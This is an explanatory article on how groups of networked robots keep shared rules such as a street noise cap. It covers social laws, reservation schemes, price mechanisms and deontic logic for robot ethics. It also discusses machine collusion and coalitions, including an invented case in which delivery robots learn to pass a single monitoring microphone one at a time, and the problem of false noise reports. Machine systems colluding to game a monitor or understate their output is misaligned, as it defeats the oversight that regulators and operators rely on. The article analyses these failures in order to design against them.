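# Networked robots and shared rules: collective compliance, collusion and the fear of machine coalitions

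## What networked robots are and what it means for them to share a rule

A networked robot is a physical machine that senses, acts, and exchanges data with other machines or people over a network. Delivery robots on pavements and driverless taxis are networked robots. The network can be as small as the short-range radio between a few robots in one field, or as large as the internet. *Networked Robots*, a page by a committee of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, divides the machines into tele-operated robots, which take commands from human supervisors over the network, and autonomous ones, which exchange data with other robots and with sensors. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself. It has no body, so it is not a networked robot, but several agents working together raise many of the same questions.

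Work on networked robots began with remote control. Isler, Sadler and colleagues, in *Networked Robots [TC Spotlight]*, trace the technical committee on networked robots back to 2001, when it studied robots that people steered over the internet. By the time they wrote, most of its research concerned networks of robots and cloud robotics, in which remote machines handle part of a robot's storage and computation. Engineers had put several hundred networked robots online for public use by 2012, according to a handbook chapter also titled *Networked Robots*. The current definition from euRobotics (2025), a European robotics association, emphasizes that the machines share data, coordinate actions and perceive their surroundings collectively.

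Robots were first connected for practical reasons. A single robot has a limited sensing range, payload and battery, and *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) traces robot teams back to those limits. A team can cover more ground, see from several viewpoints and keep working when a member fails. Connected robots can also use what other machines have already worked out. RoboEarth, which the European Union funded from 2009 to 2013, built a shared store of maps, object models and task descriptions for this purpose. The same connection lets a manufacturer correct a fault in every machine at once, and lets a person take over when a robot gets stuck at a kerb.

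Legal writers noticed early that networking robots changes where things go wrong. *Networked Robots* (Weng, 2011), a workshop paper on legal implications, starts with the trouble robots have in unstructured surroundings, where too many different things can happen for a designer to list them. Weng called the resulting danger "open texture risk", after a legal idea. The Foresight Institute's *robo ethics paper and open texture risk* explains that lawyers found out long before roboticists that nobody can specify actions in the real world precisely. Weng argued that networks should reduce this risk by giving robots structured information about the physical world, but that the risk would then move into the virtual one. For example, a delivery robot with a shared map no longer has to guess where the kerb is, but it now depends on the map being right, on the connection holding and on nobody having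 tampered with either. Weng predicts where the risk would go but doesn't measure whether the total would grow or shrink.

### Fleets and swarms

Two kinds of robot group recur throughout the subject, fleets and swarms. In a fleet, one operator runs many robots, usually with the same software and a control centre that can monitor and instruct all of them. In a swarm, the group's behaviour arises from local decisions, without a central controller. *Distributed Multi-Coverage for Robot Swarms* (2026) describes a swarm precisely. Each robot detects things only within a maximum sensing radius and exchanges data only with neighbours inside its communication range. It has no knowledge of the global state, though it starts with a few facts about the whole, including the bounds of the workspace and the number of robots in it.

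Some systems take mixed forms. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* reviews market-based methods in which robots bid for tasks and settle on an allocation without a single supervisor, so they mainly share a record of which robot has taken on which task. Several fleets in one place can also each have their own control centre but no shared one.

### Rules on one robot, on a pair and on a group

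A robot can break a rule, unlike a physical limit. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines norms as rules that determine, for a given situation, which actions are permitted, required or prohibited. Breaking a norm may improve a robot's performance as well as bring a sanction. A shared rule is a legal or ethical requirement of this kind that applies to several robots at once.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, sort such rules into individual, pairwise and collective ones, which differ in practice in the data needed to check them. In its standards for sidewalk delivery robots, the City of Boston asks that they go not much faster than 5 miles an hour around pedestrians and weigh no more than 150 pounds with cargo. A robot can check its speed from its own wheels. To check a rule that two robots must keep a certain distance apart, it also needs the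 other robot's position, from a sensor or a message. Boston also wants a limit on how many robots operate "at any one time". This is a collective limit, a shared rule about a total or a joint outcome that no single robot can check from its own behaviour.

Batzorig and colleagues define a group's total violation as the sum of each robot's violations, each pair's violations, and one term for the group as a whole. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if every rule at every level holds. A group can therefore be in breach even when each member keeps all its individual rules. They illustrated this with 200 simulated episodes in which four agents crossed a shared square, each heading for a random goal. With no regulation, agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that enforced only the individual rules reduced this to 17.9%, one that also enforced the pairwise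 rules reduced it to 3.1%, and a full version with a collective term against deadlock reduced it to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4% to 91.5%.

The first of those comparisons is not very informative, because the individual filter had no access to the distance between agents and so could hardly have protected it. The loss of about five points from keeping the wider rules is more informative, although it was measured only for simulated agents in a toy setting. Batzorig and colleagues also leave open how the agents should divide responsibility for the pairwise and collective terms, which is the hard part when different companies own the agents.

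### A street with a noise cap

Suppose that three companies run delivery robots on one street, and the city caps the total noise the robots make there. This example is invented, but it draws on real cases. San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots* reports that two companies, Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, had 35 robots between them in San Jose when city officials presented a plan for operating permits. Miami Today's *Miami Beach rolling out protocols for delivery robots* (2025) reports that a Miami Beach city commissioner, expecting "a lot of bots around the city", promised to find out what noise they would emit.

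Say the city measures at a house front halfway down the street, the cap there is 65 decibels, and each robot on its own produces 55 decibels at that point. Decibels are logarithmic, so levels do not simply add up. The total is

L = 10 · log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10) + … + 10^(Lₙ/10)),

which for n equally loud robots comes to 55 + 10 · log₁₀ n. Four robots make about 61 decibels and ten make exactly 65.

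Company A has four robots in the street, and companies B and C have three each. Their combined noise is just within the cap. Then company C sends out one more robot at the far end of the street, and the total rises to 65.4 decibels. The increase is too small for anyone to hear, but it puts the street over the cap. The speed, motor settings and speaker volume of company A's robots haven't changed. A robot can't use these data, or any others that are consistent with both compliance and a breach, to determine whether the street is over the cap.

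Better sensors on the robot are of limited help. A microphone measures sound at the robot's own position, while the city measures it at the house front. The robot's own motor, half a metre away, drowns out the others, because in open air the sound of an identical motor fifty metres away arrives 40 decibels weaker. The microphone also picks up buses and conversation, which the cap does not count, and the signal does not identify the source of each sound. A camera can count the robots in view, but it misses those around the corner and cannot measure how loud any of them are. Company A's control centre has exact figures for four robots but none for the other seven. Unlike these robots, the swarm robots described above start out with the size of their group, despite their short sensing range.

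Together, however, the eleven robots hold all the information needed. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, which first appeared in 1984, Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge, meaning that someone who had all the members' information would know the fact, even if no member knows it. They describe communication as transforming a system's state of knowledge. In the street, it would have to turn eleven separate figures into one total that some machine or person can compare with the cap. Halpern and Moses also proved that common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, is unattainable in practical systems, though weaker versions are attainable in many cases of interest.

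Weng's point applies more strongly here. A robot can keep to a speed limit by controlling its own speed, but to keep to a shared noise cap it relies on reports from other companies' machines, and a false or missing report can put the whole street over the cap.

### Coordination, collusion and coalitions

Coordination means choosing actions based on what the other robots do or will do, whether or not anyone approved it. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as robots with no hostile intention towards one another exchanging information to plan interdependent tasks. The paper adds that receiving a message or sensing another robot counts as coordination only if the information affects what the robots decide. The non-hostility condition covers the robots' relations with each other but not with a supervisor, so robots that jointly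 evade an inspector could also meet it.

Collusion is coordination that benefits the machines or their operators by defeating a rule or a supervisor's purpose. A machine coalition is a group of machines that keeps acting together for an aim its operators did not set. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that nobody programmed into any single member. It is fairly common and may be harmless or harmful. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on systems of many agents, notes that even simple local rules can produce effects that are hard to predict, verify or control.

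*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures in groups of AI systems by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

- Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. In one of their experiments, two language models that the researchers had trained on driving conventions, one on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and one on Indian rules, failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Untrained versions failed in 2 of 40.
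- Conflict covers agents with different objectives who end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In the street, each company earns more with one extra robot. If all three add one and the city then bans the lot, they have harmed themselves.
- Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when competing sellers keep prices up together.

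The driving experiment used old models (GPT-3.5), and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as systems get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may get worse as systems become more capable. The answer to their second question also depends on who is asking and about what. The city wants the three companies' robots to exchange noise figures but not delivery prices, and one data link can carry both.

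Karam and colleagues describe a warehouse in which each robot broadcasts which package it is about to fetch, so that no two robots go for the same one. This case is easy to classify because the operator wants the robots to coordinate and they don't defeat any rule by doing so.

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a real case of emergent behaviour. In the summer of 2024 they began to wait for passengers in a San Francisco parking lot, and neighbours heard them honk at each other at all hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). Each car honked when it sensed an object or another car getting too close, according to Kothari's *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (2024). That rule is harmless with one car in the lot, but residents said that the noise got worse as more cars arrived and could go on for up to an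 hour from as early as 4 a.m., according to Government Technology's *Where are Waymo robotaxis honking at all hours of the night?* Nobody programmed the cars to make this noise together, and they did not coordinate it, because no car planned its honking around that of the others. Without coordination there is no collusion. The case fits Hammond and colleagues' scheme only loosely. Miscoordination is the closest category, but it presupposes an objective that the agents failed to reach, and the reported rule did not include keeping the neighbourhood quiet.

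A third case is less clear. Suppose the city enforces its noise cap with a single microphone on a lamp post, and the software of all three companies adjusts routes and timing to avoid fines. After some weeks the robots pass the lamp post one at a time, so the readings stay under the cap while the rest of the street is as loud as before. The operators benefit and the city's purpose fails, which satisfies half of the definition of collusion. It is harder to say whether the robots coordinate, since they send each other no messages. Each may wait because it detects another robot near the post, or each may have learnt a time of day when fines are rare, or all three companies may have bought the same route planner with the same fixed timetable. Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion, which depends on whether the parties communicate, may not hold for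 machines, whose decisions can also be correlated through a common cause. It can also be hard to ascribe any intent to the simpler systems.

The city could narrow down the explanation by asking company A to shift its robots' schedule by an hour and watching whether the other robots adjust. If they do, their choices depend on company A's, and the pattern is collusion under the definition above, which requires neither secrecy nor intent. If they keep to their old times, a common timetable becomes the more likely explanation, and the city's questions would then be for whoever wrote it. In either case, the robots would not be a machine coalition, because the aim of avoiding fines came from their operators.

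## How a group of robots can keep a common rule

The three companies in the invented street could stay under the noise cap by agreeing in advance how many robots each may run, or by requesting a slot each time a robot is about to enter. Or someone could put a price on noise and raise it until the total falls to the cap. Most of the research behind these methods concerns other problems, such as keeping warehouse robots from colliding or getting cars across a junction. The methods differ mainly in how much the robots must communicate while they work, which affects what happens when a message is lost or a robot cheats.

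### Conventions fixed in advance

Robots need the least communication to coordinate when their programmers agree on a rule before anyone switches them on. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) called such a rule a social law in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They had in mind a plan at Stanford to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by different members of the department. A single programmer could in principle write the code for all the robots and plan for every possible interaction, but would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, the programmers could work independently and let the robots resolve conflicts by negotiating or appealing to a central controller. With many robots, the controller might receive more appeals than it can handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. If every robot follows a social law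 such as keeping to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

Formally, a social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action in any state where a given condition holds. One constraint might forbid a robot to move left when it is on an odd row. A law also has to leave the robots able to do their jobs, so the designer picks out the states that a robot may need to travel between, such as standing at a particular shelf. Shoham and Tennenholtz call these focal states. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, a robot has a legal plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the rest of the robots do within the law. Every extra prohibition makes the other robots more predictable, but it also removes an action that a robot might need. A law against all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot could travel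 between focal states.

The main example is a grid of n by n squares, which could be the aisles of a warehouse. In each time step a robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay put, and two robots on the same square have collided. The simplest law works for robots without sensors. They all keep moving along one snaking loop that passes through every square, so they never collide and each eventually reaches every square. On a 100 by 100 grid the loop has 10,000 squares, and a robot that needs to reach the square just behind it has to travel almost the whole loop.

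A better law assumes that each robot can detect others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the squares. Robots move right on odd rows and left on even ones, and down odd columns and up even ones. At a crossing, the robot that arrived first goes first, and robots travelling along columns win ties. A robot may switch between rows and columns only a small, fixed number of times before it turns off into the block that contains its destination. Inside the block it follows a prescribed route with prescribed waiting times. Shoham and Tennenholtz admit that this part looks strange, but their proof depends on it.

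Under this law no robots collide, and a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most t + 2n steps, plus a remainder that is negligible next to n on large grids. A trip of n steps can therefore take about three times as long. On long trips the robots use hardly any extra energy, because they can switch off while they wait. If they can also stop and start easily, a version of the law without the long waits brings travel times close to those on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that building robots that accelerate well might matter more than designing a sophisticated communication scheme for them.

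These results hold only if there are few robots for the size of the grid, at most on the order of √n. On more crowded grids, a stricter law lets a robot reach any square within 4n steps, or 400 on the 100 by 100 grid, without sensors or stops. Under this law, a robot with several errands has less freedom to choose their order.

Shoham and Tennenholtz present this as a demonstration on idealised robots that move in lockstep. Their grid also has no collective limit, since avoiding collisions is a rule about pairs. To cover the street's noise cap, a convention has to divide the total into individual shares, say four robots for company A and three each for companies B and C. If each company keeps to its share, the street never has more than ten robots, and no robot needs information about the others. But fixed shares waste capacity, because company A still can't send out a fifth robot when all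 of company B's are charging. A fourth company also has no share until everyone renegotiates.

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed the grid laws by hand, then asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the robots' states and actions. This problem is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds a law quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof takes a standard problem in logic, whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula, and translates it into the design of a law. Each clause of the formula becomes a step that the robot has to take, and an action works only if the law forbids its opposite, so a useful law exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

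The problem stays NP-complete even if the number of possible transitions in each state is small, of the order of log N for a robot with N states. It becomes tractable if three more conditions hold:

- The number of focal states has a fixed upper limit.
- Between any two focal states there is a plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
- There is also a plan that is short, with a number of steps of the order of log N / log log N.

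If any one of them is missing, the problem is NP-complete again. Another way to make the problem tractable is to describe the robot as a set of nearly independent components, such as its location, orientation and arm position, with only a few laws applying to each.

The difficulty matters less than it would for route planning, because the designers only have to find the law once, as long as the robots and their surroundings stay the same. On a street where companies update their robots' software every few weeks, someone would have to check after each update whether the law is still useful.

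Robots can also arrive at a convention by trial and error. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for this called Cha and tests it on a simulated traffic junction. When an agent foresees a conflict with another, it creates a neutral rule that it *may* go in that situation. Each time the situation recurs, the agent goes or waits, receives a payoff that depends on both agents' choices, and updates its estimate of the value of each option. With experience, "may go" becomes "must go" or "must not go".

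Such a rule can be unfair, since a car on a side road might wait indefinitely while traffic flows past on the main road. Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore had each agent compare its accumulated losses with the other's. Once the gap exceeds a threshold, a penalty they call guilt builds up until the agent with right of way lets the other through. In their simulations, this could improve both total gains and fairness. The method suits customs better than legal limits, because the agents learn partly by choosing at random, most often at the beginning, and a city is unlikely to accept a noise cap that robots follow only once they have learnt it.

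### From a written norm to a robot's plan

An agreed rule still has to reach the software that chooses a robot's movements. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) does this by keeping the abstract rule separate from the physical setting. An *institution* lists roles, actions, objects and norms. A trading institution, for example, has a buyer, a seller and a norm that the buyer must pay. A *domain* lists what is physically there, including the particular robots and people, what each can do, and variables that change over time, such as an object's position. A *grounding* connects the two. In the paper's example, a small humanoid robot called Nao counts as the buyer, a woman called Sally as the seller, handing something over as paying, and cash as the means of payment.

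Each norm then becomes a condition on how the variables change over time. "The buyer must pay" becomes:

for every agent a in the role of buyer, there is a behaviour b that counts as paying and a time t such that active(b, a) is true at t.

The norm that payment comes before delivery becomes the condition that the robot finishes handing over the cash before it starts to take the goods. Such conditions form a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. When the robot, Nao, gives Sally cash and she gives it a battery, every constraint holds. If she gives it cash instead, the check fails because cash doesn't count as goods.

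A planner can use the same constraints before the robots act, by searching only for plans that satisfy them. Tomic and colleagues tried this with two robots playing a game of chase, in which the runner had to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word beginning with each one. To let a child take the runner's place, they changed only one assignment in the grounding and left the rules as they were. They gave no planning times for larger groups, so it is unclear how the method scales.

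One kind of norm in the framework, the cardinality norm, works as a collective limit by setting the minimum and maximum number of agents that may hold a role. A limit of ten delivery robots in a street would be a maximum of ten for that role. Software can check this easily in the game, because a single module assigns all the roles and has the full list. The street has no such module, so company A could add the city's limit to its planner as a constraint but still wouldn't know how many robots the other companies had there.

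### Reservations

In a reservation scheme, a robot asks permission before it acts, and a program with a record of all earlier bookings accepts or refuses. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes such a scheme in detail for driverless cars at a road junction. A program in each car, called the driver agent, sends requests to a program at the junction, called the intersection manager.

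1. The approaching car sends a request with its expected time and speed of arrival, the direction it wants to take, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager treats the junction as a grid of tiles. It simulates the car's path across them and notes which tiles the car would cover at each moment, with a safety margin.
3. If another car has already booked one of those tiles for the same moment, the path fails. The manager first tries a path on which the car accelerates, then one at constant speed, and refuses the request if both fail.
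4. If a path is free, the manager books its tiles and sends a confirmation that fixes the car's exit lane and its acceleration.
5. The car crosses as confirmed and reports that it has finished. A car with a refused request slows down and asks again, and a car that can't keep its booking cancels it.

No car may enter without a confirmed booking. The driver agent needs no information about how the manager decides, so the manager's policy can change without any change to the cars.

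Dresner and Stone had to fix this scheme several times after running it in simulation. In an early version, cars had to cross at constant speed. A car that had slowed down while waiting for a booking therefore crossed slowly and held its tiles for longer, so the next car had to slow down even more. In heavy traffic this continued until traffic stopped at the junction, although no cars had collided. They solved this by letting cars accelerate inside the junction and by refusing constant-speed crossings below 10 metres per second. Cars at the back of a queue also booked space that the car at the front needed. After refusing a request, the manager now temporarily rejects requests from cars further back in the same lane.

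In the simulations, delays were far shorter than at traffic lights. The first tests used one lane in each direction and no turning. At the highest traffic level, a junction with only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey, while traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all over capacity. In a fuller version, with three lanes in each of four directions and some cars turning, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds at high traffic levels. In the same software, a stop sign added about 3 seconds even in light traffic.

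Human drivers reduce the advantage because they follow ordinary traffic lights, so the manager has to keep clear every tile that a human driver with a green or yellow light could use. Autonomous cars can still book a path through the remaining tiles on a red light. Average delays fell as the share of human drivers fell, but the light pattern that left the most room for bookings worked well only when fewer than about one in ten drivers were human.

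All these figures come from simulated cars that closely follow their booked paths. The short delays depend on letting cars pass close to each other, so a burst tyre could cause a worse collision than at an ordinary junction. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, accept that engineers must deal with such safety and reliability problems before anyone can benefit.

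The scheme also works for the noise cap if the manager counts robots instead of tiles. A robot requests one of ten places before it enters the street and gives the place back when it leaves. The manager refuses requests while all ten are taken. This avoids the waste of fixed shares, because company A can use the places that company B leaves empty. It also gives the manager the total, which no single robot could work out.

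It doesn't settle who should get the places. Dresner and Stone's basic policy serves requests in order of arrival, and *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) defends this as simple and needing the least information. But a robot delivering pizza goes ahead of one delivering urgent medicine if it asks a moment earlier. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) discusses an alternative by Vasirani and Ossowski, in which vehicles bid for reservations in an auction so that drivers who value time more can cross sooner.

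Every car also depends on the manager, so if it stops working, no car can get a new booking. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a version without a manager, in which the cars arrange the crossing among themselves. This version keeps many of the benefits at junctions with low to moderate traffic and needs no special roadside equipment.

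### Flight plans shared between rival drone operators

Drone operators already use a form of reservation. ASTM F3548, a technical standard from ASTM International, sets out how the planning services of competing operators exchange flight plans. A plan consists of blocks of airspace with start and end times. A shared index records which service has a flight planned in which area, but no central manager approves the flights. A service that plans a new flight looks up the area in the index, fetches the details directly from the other services concerned, and changes its own plan if the blocks conflict.

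To enter a flight in the index, the service must also present the current version codes of the surrounding plans. This prevents an error that could easily occur with robots in the street. If nine robots are out, companies A and B could both look up the number at the same moment and both send a tenth. With version codes, A's entry makes B's information out of date, and the index rejects B's entry until B checks the number again.

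In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration announced that it had authorised Wing and Zipline, two rival drone delivery companies, to fly beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace near Dallas while sharing flight plans. It used individual approvals, and in August 2025 it proposed a general rule for such flights. The European Union's regulation on "U-space", its term for airspace with digital services for drones, has applied since January 2023. In areas that a member state designates, an operator needs authorisation from a service provider before each flight, and the provider handles requests of equal priority in the order they arrive.

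Sharing flight plans keeps the plans from conflicting, but it doesn't guarantee that the drones follow them. If a drone leaves its block of airspace, its service has to alert the others, and other systems then have to prevent a collision. The shared rule also covers only pairs of flights, so limiting the total noise over a neighbourhood would require an additional count.

### A price on the total

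The city only needs total noise to stay under the cap, whichever companies make it. Fixed shares and first-come, first-served bookings both meet the cap, but they may give places to companies that gain little from them. With a price on noise, the companies that gain most from the places keep them, and the city doesn't have to ask what each place is worth to them.

Since decibels don't simply add up, let one unit of noise be the sound power that one robot running for the whole hour contributes at the house front. Half a unit is then a robot that is in the street for half the hour. Suppose the city sets a night-time cap of C = 6 units, which is about 63 decibels with the robots described earlier. Suppose also that a company which makes x units of noise gains a benefit of a·x − x²/2, with a = 4 for company A, 3 for company B and 2 for company C. These figures are invented, but the shape is plausible,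 since each additional robot brings in less than the one before. The problem is to

maximise the sum of aᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2 over the three companies, subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ C.

Without a cap, each company increases its noise until more of it brings no further benefit, at x = a. The total is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 units. With a price λ on each unit, a company does best where aᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − λxᵢ is greatest, which is at xᵢ = aᵢ − λ, or at zero if the price is higher than aᵢ. It can work this out without knowing anything about the other companies. Whoever runs the scheme needs only the total, and changes the price after each round by the rule

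λ ← max(0, λ + α(total load − C)).

The price rises when the street is over the cap and falls when it is under, but never below zero. α sets how strongly the price responds. The table shows the first rounds for α = 0.2 and two starting prices.

| Round | Price, starting at 0 | Total load | Price, starting at 4 | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 7.20 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
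| 2 | 0.84 | 6.48 | 1.88 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 6.19 | 1.35 | 4.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 6.08 | 1.14 | 5.58 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 6.03 | 1.06 | 5.83 |

In both cases the price tends to 1 and the loads tend to 3, 2 and 1, which add up to the cap. The total benefit is then 13, and moving allowance from one company to another can't increase it, because a little more noise would be worth the same to all three. Equal shares of 2 units each would give a total of 12. If the companies booked in order of arrival and each took as much as it wanted, the total would be between 10 and 12, depending on who came first.

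However, the street that starts at a price of zero breaks the cap in every round, although the excess shrinks by 60% each time, from 3 units to 1.2 and then to 0.48. Such a small excess would hardly matter if the cap were a target, but it does matter for a legal limit. With a starting price of 4, at which even company A stays at home, the total approaches the cap from below and never crosses it. The drawback is that the street is nearly empty in the first rounds.

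A careful start keeps the total within the cap only until conditions change. If company A gets a rush of orders and its a rises from 4 to 5.5 while the price is 1, the total jumps to 7.5 units and falls only as the price rises. The city could leave a margin by setting C below the legal cap. Or the companies' computers could run the rounds before any robot sets out, exchanging planned loads instead of real ones. The overshoot would then occur only in the calculation, and the companies could trim any small remaining excess before the robots leave.

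The reaction strength α also has to suit the number of companies. While all three companies are active, each round multiplies the gap between the total and the cap by 1 − 3α, where 3 is the number of companies. With α = 1/3, the total reaches the cap in a single step. Above 1/3, it jumps from one side of the cap to the other, and from 2/3 upwards these swings no longer die out. With ten companies of the same kind, α = 0.2 gives a factor of 1 − 10 · 0.2 = −1, so the total would swing above and below the cap by the same amount indefinitely. A setting that works well for three companies can therefore fail when more join, even if they all follow the scheme.

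The price can be a real charge or only a number that the companies' software takes into account. If it is only a number, company A has a reason to ignore it, because using 4 units instead of 3 would raise its benefit from 7.5 to 8. A real charge of 1 per unit removes this incentive, because the fourth unit would cost 1 and add only 0.5 in benefit.

### Lost messages, false reports and newcomers

Robots that follow a fixed convention don't exchange messages, so they can't lose any. The robots that circulate on the snaking loop don't even need sensors. Dresner and Stone designed their junction so that a lost message causes a delay but never a collision. A car whose request or confirmation goes missing has no booking, so it stays out of the junction and tries again. In the street, the most awkward message to lose would be the one reporting that a robot has left, because its place would stay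 blocked and the street would be quieter than it had to be.

With a price, the outcome depends on which message goes missing. If company A never receives the new prices and acts as if the price were zero, it makes 4 units of noise. The price for the others rises to 1.5, and they cut back to 1.5 and 0.5. The total is still 6, but companies B and C have made the cut that A would have made. If company A's reports go missing instead and the scheme counts them as zero, it counts at most 5 units from the other two, so the price stays at zero and the real total stays at 9. The safe choice is to count a silent company at its full load of 4. The price then rises to 1.5, and the real total settles at 4.5, well under the cap.

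False reports don't arise under a convention either, since nobody reports anything, although a company can still break the convention. Dresner and Stone limited the opportunity for lying by choosing what information cars send to the manager. Knowing the cars' positions would help the manager judge which one is at the front of a queue, but cars could give false positions. The manager instead estimates a car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. Dresner and Stone argue that a car has no incentive to misstate these numbers. Emergency vehicles are harder to handle because any car would gain from claiming to be an ambulance, so Dresner and Stone suggest a secret key or another cryptographic check.

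A noise scheme gives companies a stronger reason to misreport, because they pay for the noise they report. A faulty meter can also produce a false report without any dishonesty. Suppose company A responds correctly to the price but reports only half its noise. The price settles at 0.4 and the reports add up to exactly 6 units, but the real total is 7.8. A microphone at the house front might reveal the excess, but not which company caused it. If several companies colluded to understate their noise, comparing their reports wouldn't help either. Learnt conventions are similarly vulnerable to false reports. In Cha, agents pass their experience on to newcomers of the same type, and Mashayekhi and colleagues assume they do so truthfully.

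A new robot that cooperates is fairly easy to include. It can download the convention, send requests in the standard format or respond to the current price. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* proposes that, before acting, a new robot should also read the team's shared record of what the other robots have seen and are working on.

The most serious problem for a convention is a newcomer that ignores it. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved their results on the assumption that every robot obeys, so one robot driving the wrong way down a one-way street invalidates them. They left open how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that when agents have different designers, some designers might find it irrational to follow a given law. He therefore studied whether a law is stable, which the earlier theory had neglected. In the street, the fixed shares of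 four, three and three are not stable without a penalty if an extra robot earns its owner money and the neighbours bear the noise.

A car that enters a junction without a booking can hit one that has booked. Dresner and Stone concede that no scheme can rule this out, just as no traffic light can stop a driver from steering into oncoming traffic. Their manager can send an emergency stop message when it detects a major problem. ASU News' *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* (2020) reports on an Arizona State University algorithm for managing autonomous traffic safely at intersections under real-world conditions.

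The price method copes better with a company that ignores it, provided the scheme measures the total noise instead of adding up reports. Suppose a fourth company makes 2 units of noise and ignores the price. If the measured total includes its noise, the price rises to about 1.67, and companies A, B and C cut back to roughly 2.33, 1.33 and 0.33. The street stays at 6 units, but the companies that follow the scheme have to make less noise to offset the one that doesn't, which gives them a reason to leave too. If only the members' reports count, the price stays at 1 and the street has 8 units. A newcomer that makes more than 6 units by itself puts the street over the cap at any price, and the city then has to find its operator and stop it.

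## Ethical duties that depend on what several robots do

Under the street's noise cap, each robot adds a fixed amount to a total. Many ethical requirements don't reduce to a simple sum, because whether one robot's action is right depends on what another robot does at the same time. As with the cap, each robot can pass its own check while the group does the wrong thing.

The philosopher Donald Regan made this point with an example, described in *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about his work. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10; if neither pushes, 6; if only one pushes, 0. Suppose neither pushes. If either one had pushed alone, the result would have fallen from 6 to 0. Each has therefore satisfied act utilitarianism, the theory that a person should choose whichever act has the best consequences in the circumstances, but together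 they have missed the best result.

One commenter objects that Whiff and Poof could agree to push. The reply under the post is that if they agree and then both fail to push, each still passes the individual test. Under Regan's remedy, each agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. Another commenter points out that if the buttons work only for a moment, agents who look for partners first will be too late. Robots have the same difficulty, since they usually need to exchange messages to identify partners.

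### Two robots on a hospital ward

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should take only actions that a computer can prove permissible under an ethical code people have chosen. They write this code in a deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission. Their example is an intensive care ward with two robots, R1 and R2. R1 looks after a patient on life support, and could turn off that support without authorisation to free organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay a costly painkiller to save the hospital money.

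There are four candidate codes. Two of them regulate only one robot, and the other two extend them to both:

- J requires R1 to end life support.
- J* includes J and also requires R2 to delay the painkiller.
- O forbids R2 to delay the painkiller.
- O* includes O and also forbids R1 to end life support.

The outcome depends on what both robots do.

| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the painkiller on time | best (+!!) |
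| keeps life support on | delays the painkiller | bad (−) |
| ends life support | gives the painkiller on time | worse (−!) |
| ends life support | delays the painkiller | worst (−!!) |

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, gave a version of this example to Hyper, a program that searches for logical proofs. They used standard deontic logic, in which □P means that P is obligatory and ◇P that P is permitted. The logic interprets an obligation as something that holds in every ideal world, that is, every situation in which all the obligations hold. To find out whether O* guarantees the best outcome, they asked Hyper whether this formula could be true:

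N ∧ O* ∧ ◇¬(+!!)

N stands for the definitions of the codes and the ranking of outcomes. The last part of the formula states that some ideal world lacks the best outcome. Hyper took about 2.6 seconds to show that the formula is contradictory, and the proof is short enough to follow by hand. In any ideal world under O*, R2 gives the painkiller on time and R1 keeps life support on. The ranking defines that combination as the best outcome, so every ideal world has the best outcome.

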